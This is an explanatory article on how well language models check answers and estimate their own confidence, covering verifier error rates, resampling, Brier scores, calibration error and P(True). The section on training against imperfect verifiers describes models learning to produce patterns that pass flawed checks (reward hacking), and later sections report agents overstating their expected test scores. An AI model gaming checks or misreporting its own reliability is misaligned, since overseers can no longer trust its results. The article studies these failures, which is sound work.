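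Zhou and colleagues measured the two kinds of verifier error separately. They had 15 models (14 open ones and GPT-4o) attempt 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks 64 times each. They defined a problem's difficulty as the models' average success rate on it. Without seeing the right answer, each model then judged up to eight answers per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible.

As problems became easier, the verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers (the TPR), but the share of wrong answers they rejected (the TNR) showed no consistent trend. Their written reasoning suggests that the TPR was lower on harder problems because they often solved the problem themselves and rejected correct answers that disagreed with their own wrong solutions. On hard problems, 39% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

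The main effect of a stronger answering model was a lower true negative rate (TNR), so filtering helped weaker models more. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too, and the relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, so switching to the best verifier in the study would have made little difference.

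These models are old, and newer work only partly confirms the findings. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, from October 2026, found that on three programming benchmarks, wrong acceptances also rise with the answering model's ability. But it reanalysed published data, some of it from models as old as Llama 3, so it provides little evidence about current models. For verifiers that give scores, it attributes the rise to the acceptance threshold. Choosing a new threshold for each answering model might therefore recover some of the lost TNR.

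### Models that solve better than they check

Current models can be much worse at checking reasoning than at producing it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could spot flawed reasoning in mathematical solutions with correct final answers. They created the flaws by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or making the argument circular. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Claude Fable 5 spotted the most flawed solutions, 83.4%, while GPT-5 spotted 51.6%. On a set of easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% and spotted 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

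When the final answer was wrong as well, the models caught at least 97.4% of the bad solutions. When it was right, they often worked out the answer themselves, saw that it matched, and then missed or excused the faulty steps. One solution asserted that a collection contained 20 toy trucks and cited invented principles to support this. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain. To test whether the final answer influenced the verdict, Sun and colleagues took open models and replaced the internal activity produced by a right answer with activity produced by a wrong one. This reversed a substantial share of the verdicts. Such mistakes may not matter to a user who needs only the final number, but they do matter when the user needs the reasoning itself, as in a proof.

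*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. They were better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and missed small errors in nearly correct solutions.

Davidson and colleagues found the opposite for facts. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. The models learned to tell true statements of the facts from false ones before they could supply the facts when asked. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. After the researchers changed some facts and trained the models on the new versions, the models gave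 only the new answers but accepted both the old and new ones as correct, probably because the training sentences didn't include any statement that the old answers were false.

GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap for basketball scores. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

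Differences between the tasks explain part of the conflict. A model may have seen a score often enough to recognise it but not to recall it. Checking an argument means following every step. Being able to solve the problem can even make a model worse at this if it only compares final answers.

Checking is also easier when the wrong answers are less plausible. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". They supplied the wrong answers in their tests, whereas a verifier in ordinary use checks the answering model's best attempts.

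Accuracy at checking answers is also not directly comparable to accuracy at producing them. A model that guesses will get half of a balanced set of yes-or-no checks right but almost no open questions, so raw accuracy makes verifying look easier than it is. But a verifier can be less accurate than the answering model and still be useful. If a model solves 95% of problems and a verifier has a TPR and a TNR of 0.85, the verifier is right less often than the model, but by the odds formula about 99% of the answers it accepts are correct.

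Checking may also require a less capable model than solving does, even when checking isn't easy. When Naik and colleagues tested six models on checking proofs, the models' balanced accuracy differed by only 11 points, although frontier models are much better than small ones at solving hard problems. The small models were, however, up to 25% less consistent across repeated checks.

The useful verifier in the 95% example must catch the errors that the answering model actually makes, and a model has difficulty catching its own. Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with checks by models from the same family and from other families, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and checks by models from other families gave the largest. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the answering model, the more wrong answers it accepted.

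Training models to reason made them better at checking answers from other model families but reduced the gains from self-verification, possibly because these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

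A verifier that accepts its own errors may simply be lenient in general. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for each verifier's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the study found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it. A verifier that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept roughly 70 to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

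### Sampling until the verifier accepts

If checking an answer is easy, a developer can let the model try again until the verifier accepts one. This works well with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, because extra attempts can only help. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computing power does not distinguish these from the correct answers they accept.

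*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for a single question. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, and assume that attempts are independent. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = p · TPR. The chance that it is accepted at all is s = p · TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR). With up to N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct accepted answer is

S_N = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

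The expression in the large brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it rises with N. By Bayes' rule, the ratio a/s is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. This ratio does not depend on N, so for a given question, an answer that the verifier accepts on the tenth attempt is just as likely to be correct as one it accepts on the first.

The table shows a hard question with p = 0.1 and a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6.

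| Maximum attempts | No answer accepted | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 9.5% | 36.0% | 21% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 78.9% | 21% |

More attempts double the chance of a correct answer but also of a wrong one, mostly in cases where the user would otherwise have received no answer.

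When questions vary in difficulty, accepted answers can become less reliable as the number of attempts increases. Suppose half the questions are like the hard one in the table and the model answers the other half correctly 90% of the time. About 70% of accepted answers are correct with one attempt per question, but only 58% are with unlimited attempts, because every hard question eventually produces an accepted answer. The 2024 paper accordingly found that the best number of attempts is finite and low.

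A model can generate correct answers to many problems for which a selection method then picks a wrong one. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered problems from the MATH benchmark many times each, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

False acceptances do limited harm when the number of attempts is small. With N attempts, the loss is at most N times the average false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that has the same TPR but makes no false acceptances. For five attempts and a rate of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points.

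The formula covers systems that choose at random among accepted answers or, equivalently, take the first one accepted. If a system picks the highest-scoring answer instead, then as attempts increase its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

Repeating the check instead of the attempt also does little good if certain wrong answers reliably pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own chance of being accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers on average. If every wrong answer has a 40% chance of passing each independent check, about 1% will pass five checks. But if the verifier always accepts the same 40% and always rejects the rest, 40% will still pass all five. Testers have to use the answering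 model's own errors to find out which case applies, since artificial errors may be easier to catch.

### Training a model to pass an imperfect check

Developers also use verifiers to reward models during training. The model writes several answers to a question, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, training makes those more likely too.

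Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In a simple model of training, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = TPR + TNR − 1

A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6 has a J of 0.55. If J is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the model learns nothing useful. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Even with a positive J, random errors can lower the final accuracy when the training budget is limited.

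False acceptances that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce the pattern. If the tests for a leap-year function cover only 2023 and 2024, "divisible by four" earns full reward every time, so training doesn't correct it. If a judge accepts empty or generic responses, a model may learn to write little else. Its reward then keeps rising while its true accuracy stalls or collapses. This can happen even if such acceptances are rare at first, as long as the model produces the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it. Patterned errors that the model can't learn to trigger have only a gradual or limited effect on accuracy.

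A TNR measured before training may therefore be too high for the answers the model writes afterwards. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a more trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. For the leap-year function, a test of the year 1900 that the developer kept out of training would reveal the fault.

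## How to test whether a confidence score is any good

A confidence score can supply the p in the odds formula for each answer separately, but only if the scores are reliable. A single answer can't show whether they are, since one in ten answers given 90% confidence should be wrong. Testing a score requires many answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

Meteorologists have long tested their forecasts by comparing them with the weather that followed, which they call "verification". The World Meteorological Organization lists different verification methods for different kinds of forecast, such as a yes-or-no forecast of fog, a worded outlook for the next five days and a probability of rain. A 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so forecasters score these probabilities over many days.

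### The Brier score

The best-known score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, noted that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century. One complaint was that a forecaster could sometimes get a better score by forecasting something other than what they expected, which Brier called "hedging". The paper proposed a score that gives forecasters no reason to do this. In its usual modern form, applied to confidence scores, it is

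Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

The paper gives ten actual forecasts, and rain followed three of them. On the modern scale, the ten forecasts score about 0.10. A forecaster who could not tell wet periods from dry ones would have done best by forecasting 30% every time, which would have scored 0.21. Forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

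### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports a confidence of c. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the term before it is zero only when c equals q, so reporting q gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If q is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

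Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward overconfidence. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between c and y instead of its square. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% would give only 0.30. A model trained on this rule would learn to report 100% whenever it estimated that an answer was more likely right than wrong.

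The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and it penalizes extreme wrong claims much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, while the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. The drawback is that one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average logarithmic score infinite.

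### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration on its own, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

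For the n_b answers in bin b, compare the share that are right, acc_b, with their average confidence, conf_b. Brier made the same comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained after 7% of the forecasts that put the chance of rain below 20%, and after half of those that put it at 80% or more. Rain was more common after higher forecasts, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities to match how often it rained.

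Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, of which seven are right, and attach different confidence scores to them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the seven right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in each of the three wrong answers | 70% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.215 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.11 |

System A is the earlier case of a calibrated model whose scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer with time to check three answers would have to pick them at random and would find 0.9 errors on average. With System B, the same reviewer could check the three lowest-scored answers and find all three errors. But System B's scores are misleading, because someone who relied on every answer scored above 50% would accept all three wrong ones.

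Forecasting therefore involves two jobs, sorting cases by how likely they are and labelling each group with the right probability. Meteorologists test the two separately. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of training slides, covers reliability diagrams, which plot stated probabilities against observed frequencies, and then turns to discrimination and the curve from which the AUROC comes. The Brier score combines the two jobs. If all the answers in each group have the same confidence, then

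Brier score = calibration term − sorting term + p(1 − p)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The sorting term is the average squared gap between that share and p, the share right overall. For System A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21. Changing its confidence values can't improve this score, because all its answers are in one group whose confidence already equals p. For System B the sum is 0.11 − 0.21 + 0.21, so correcting the confidence values of its groups would bring its score down to zero.

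The last term, p(1 − p), depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% has a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than System B's, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Forecasters correct for this with a skill score, 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p)), which measures the improvement over always reporting the model's average accuracy. System B's skill is 0.48, while System A and the 99% model both have a skill of 0.

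### How bins change the result

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, System B's two groups fall into separate bins and the error is 0.215. With two bins split at 50%, all ten answers fall into the upper one. Their average confidence is 84.5% and 70% of them are right, so the error drops to 0.145. It drops because System B is underconfident in its right answers and overconfident in its wrong ones, and the two partly cancel when they share a bin. For a given set of answers, merging bins never raises the error.

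Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose System A's scores varied slightly, from 69.6% to 70.5%, and each answer had its own bin. Each bin would then be either 0% or 100% right, and the ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.42. The Brier score needs no bins, which is one reason to report it alongside the ECE.

### Repairing calibration with a temperature

When a score sorts well but has the wrong scale, temperature scaling can often repair it cheaply. It converts the confidence c to log-odds, divides by a number T, called the temperature, and converts the result back:

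c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)), where z = ln(c / (1 − c))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes scores away from it. With a temperature of 2, for example, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on answers they have already graded, then apply it to new answers.

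Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of binary scores, which divide the probability between "right" and "wrong", so the AUROC stays the same. The order can change if the temperature acts on the model's probabilities for many options. Suppose one answer has a probability of 60% and its only alternative has 40%, while the answer to another question has 61% and 39 alternatives have 1% each. With T = 2, the first answer falls to 55% and the second to 17%, so their order reverses.

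Temperature scaling hardly helps System B. No temperature can move a score of 60% below 50%, and the best temperature, about 0.9, reduces the ECE only from 0.215 to 0.21. System B needs a method that also shifts all the log-odds by a constant, which could push the 60% scores towards 0 and the 95% scores towards 100%. Ten graded answers would be far too few to justify such a large correction.

A correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found that scaling improved the confidence estimates of Mistral v0.3 7B, a small open model. They also found worse calibration on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and suggest that difficulty, ambiguity and differences from the training data all contribute.

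A model trained to estimate its own accuracy could be well calibrated on its training topics but poorly calibrated elsewhere, so a test limited to those topics could miss the problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how concentrated their answers were on one option, which can be high even when that option is wrong.

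### Calibration of current models

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, records models' self-reported confidence. Scale AI uses it to compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, so System B would score 0.33 instead of 0.215. The leaderboard still ranks models by accuracy.

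The abstract for Humanity's Last Exam, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, reports low accuracy and calibration for the leading models of the time. BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New 'Humanity's Last Exam' Benchmark* gives a calibration error of 89% for GPT-4o and more than 70% for reasoning models.

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both score 53% on the exam. Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same. A model that reports 93% confidence on every question has an error of 89 points if it is right 4% of the time, but only 40 points if it is right 53% of the time. A lower error on this exam may therefore come from more correct answers alone, without any improvement in how well the model's confidence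 separates right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the published evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 concerns abstention, meaning how often a model declines to answer. Abstention is a much coarser measure than a stated probability, but developers sometimes call it calibration too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the card's definition of calibration includes not guessing when confidence is low.

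Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 41 topics that models take without web search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with a probability c of being right earns 2c − 1 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when c is above 50%. The test rewards a model for separating answers above that threshold from those below it, but not for distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance.

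Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 per question, slightly below Mythos 5, though the difference was within the error bars. It abstained less often, and its extra right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. The net score alone doesn't show how well a model judges its own knowledge, because a model could reach 0.57 by answering everything and getting 78.5% right, or by getting 57% right and abstaining on the rest. Anthropic also publishes the split between right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but gives no calibration error with these results. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain and scores below Fable 5 on the same benchmark.

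Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's next system card, which calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In exercises with expert teams, the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This judgement concerns the model's research advice and is not based on a calibration score.

By contrast, a quick experiment in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate their general abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of AI capability. Letting models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. A model can underrate its general ability and still be overconfident in a particular answer, so these results don't conflict. None of them shows how often the strongest models are right when they report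 90% confidence. A developer who needs to know has to measure this on questions like those the model will face.

### Grading errors and small samples

Grading mistakes can make a good confidence score look bad. If the grader marks one of the seven right answers as wrong, System A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.1. System B's AUROC also falls from 1 to 0.875, and its Brier score rises from 0.11 to 0.20.

On larger samples, grading errors create false patterns. The language model judge from Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If it graded a perfectly calibrated model at the same rates, it would accept only 81% of the answers given with 95% confidence, making the model look overconfident, and 49% of the answers given with 30% confidence, making it look underconfident. A developer who fitted a temperature to these grades would pull the scores towards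 50% and make the model miscalibrated.

Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance gaps in either direction count as errors. If System A's answers all share one bin and each really has a 70% chance of being right, a random sample of ten answers gives an average ECE of 0.11, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 0.01.

The shortage of data is worst at high confidence, where users are most likely to skip a check. If a model reports 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, a sample of 100 such answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Even 300 answers without an error would only just rule out an error rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level, so confirming a claim of 99.9% takes thousands of graded answers.

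## Ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answer

The main ways of estimating a model's confidence differ in what access they need, what they produce and how much computation they take. Many commercial services return only text, so most studies of probabilities and internal activity use open models, often small ones. Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, so most of the evidence on current large models concerns the confidence that models state.

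| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | The likelihood of the exact wording | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A percentage or a phrase | A few words, or one short call |
| P(True) | The probability of the next token | The probability of "True" | One more pass over the question and answer |
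| Agreement across samples | Text only, in the simplest versions | An entropy or a share of samples | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Activation classifier | Internal activity, and graded answers to learn from | An estimated probability of being right | Almost none after training |
| Calibration training | The model's weights, and questions with known answers | A percentage | A training run, then a few words per answer |

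### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two standard scores built from these numbers. For a question x and an answer with tokens t₁ to t_L, they are

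summed log-likelihood = Σ log p(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

average log-likelihood = (summed log-likelihood) / L

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Each extra token can only lower it, so long answers look less certain than short ones. The average corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers "Britain adopted it in 1752", where each word is one token, and gives 1752 a probability of 0.3 and each of the other words 0.99. The sum corresponds to a probability of 0.29 for the whole answer, but the average corresponds to 0.78 per token. Some methods therefore give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

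Wording also matters because different texts can express the same answer. If a model divides a 90% probability equally among "1752", "In 1752" and "It was 1752", each text gets only 30%, although the model is 90% sure of the date. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also objects that the probability of a text mixes uncertainty about its meaning with variation in wording.

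Multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers avoid the wording problem, but calibration can still be poor. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and read the probabilities assigned to the letters A to D. Tuning and the chat format together made the models about 5 percentage points more accurate but raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.16 on average. For Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model they tested, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

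### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Researchers request a percentage, or a phrase from a list that runs from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to a number. The reply is generated text, so it can depend on how they ask for it.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private four-option questions. Some were physical puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse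 than the random guesser.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always reporting 83% confidence. Its skill score relative to that baseline is about 0.28. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models tended to report 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that, which is a safer error than overconfidence.

Two newer models gave useful confidence percentages on easier questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and excluded one whose answer was disputed. Each model first gave an answer and a confidence in the same response. In a second call, it estimated the probability that this answer was true. The model then answered the question from scratch in three more calls, and the researchers counted how many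 of these answers matched the original.

| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic grading had marked seven correct answers as wrong. The models made only nine and eight actual errors, so the results in the first two rows are too close to rank.

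The researchers also reworded the question about the same answers, or asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. The scores changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4 to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A developer who sets a threshold with one prompt can't assume it will work with another.

Other tests of recent large models found bigger errors, not always in the same direction. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in one test condition and mildly overconfident in the other.

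*AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict how their finished programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions had little relation to the actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points. The agents were predicting a score rather than the probability of being right, and hours of programming are harder to judge than a one-word answer.

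### P(True), where checking and estimating meet

P(True) is a form of self-verification that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model answers a question, and a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If p_T is the total probability of "True" and its spelling variants, and p_F that of "False", then

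P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F)

With 60% on "True", 20% on "False" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75.

P(True) is both a verifier and a confidence score. It takes a question and an answer, and a cut-off at 0.5 turns it into a verdict with a TPR and a TNR. But it uses only the knowledge of the model that gave the answer. If a user takes the model's stated confidence as p in the odds formula and then updates it on a P(True) verdict, much of the same evidence may count twice. The update is valid only if the TPR and TNR were measured on answers with a similar stated confidence.

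*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether P(True) is worth its extra pass. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's answer was the option with the highest average log-likelihood. Phalod converted the options' likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1 and used the highest as the confidence. P(True) was computed for the same answer. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

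| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

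On ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, it lowered TinyLlama's from 0.562 to 0.363, which means the self-check tended to score wrong answers above right ones. Phalod suggests that a self-check may detect an unreliable calculation but not a fluent false statement that the model has learned, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to prove this. Model size alone doesn't explain the results, since the largest model gained nothing from checking itself.

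Both likelihood scores come from the pass that chooses the answer, so they need almost no extra computation. P(True) needs another pass over the question and answer, although that pass is short because it produces only one token. The summed likelihood is therefore the baseline for judging P(True), which had a higher AUROC for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge and for none on TruthfulQA. The comparison isn't exact, because the summed likelihood sometimes picks a different option and Phalod graded it on its own choices. Even on ARC-Challenge, P(True) has less of an advantage when the scores are used to decide which questions to answer. If Qwen-7B answers only the half of the questions with the highest scores, it gets 12% of them wrong with P(True) and 15% with the summed likelihood. If it answers 80% of them, it gets 27% wrong with P(True) and 24% with the summed likelihood.

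A P(True) score can also sort answers well without accurately estimating the probability that each is correct. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.27 to 0.37 on three benchmarks for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Translating the checking instruction, but not the question or answer, changed the error by up to 0.04.

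Meyer and colleagues' second call is a version of P(True) for models that return only text. It sorted both models' answers well but was badly calibrated for DeepSeek Flash, which rated its answers 78% likely to be right on average, when 91% were right.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

One reason for inflated scores may be that the model treats the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers to models either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On MMLU, the six open models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Language models often defer to users, which would have produced the opposite result.

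The models' confidence was also incoherent. The researchers asked about each of a question's four options in turn, and the scores should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when they presented the options as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they put the options in the user's message, depending on how they asked.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had supplied it. This requires no training and improved calibration on every benchmark they tried. The MMLU results probably overstate the benefit, because three of every four answers shown to the model were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence improves calibration on such a set. But the difference also appeared on open questions, drawn from school mathematics problems and an open-ended version of MMLU, where treating the answer as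 the model's own raised the average calibration error by 0.06 to 0.18. It raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so presenting the answer as the user's mostly corrects the overall level of confidence and may do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Agreement across samples

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give different ones when asked repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this variation after grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second, usually small, language model judges that each implies the other. If the question is when Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar, "1752" and "Britain switched in 1752" count as one answer.

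Suppose a model answers the question about Britain ten times. Seven answers mean 1752, two mean 1582 and one means 1700. If each group's probability is its share of the samples, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Grouping by exact wording would overstate the uncertainty. If the seven correct answers came in four wordings (three, two, one and one) and the other three were all worded differently, the entropy would be 1.83. Kuhn and colleagues' version weights each group by the probabilities of its texts instead of counting samples, so it needs access to token probabilities.

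Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so a user who received the lone answer of 1700 would see the same 0.80 as one who received 1752. To score a single answer, one can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 70% for 1752 and 10% for 1700.

This method takes a lot of compute, because ten samples take ten times as much as one, and each sample takes a lot when the model reasons at length. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 90 further judgements, although comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer.

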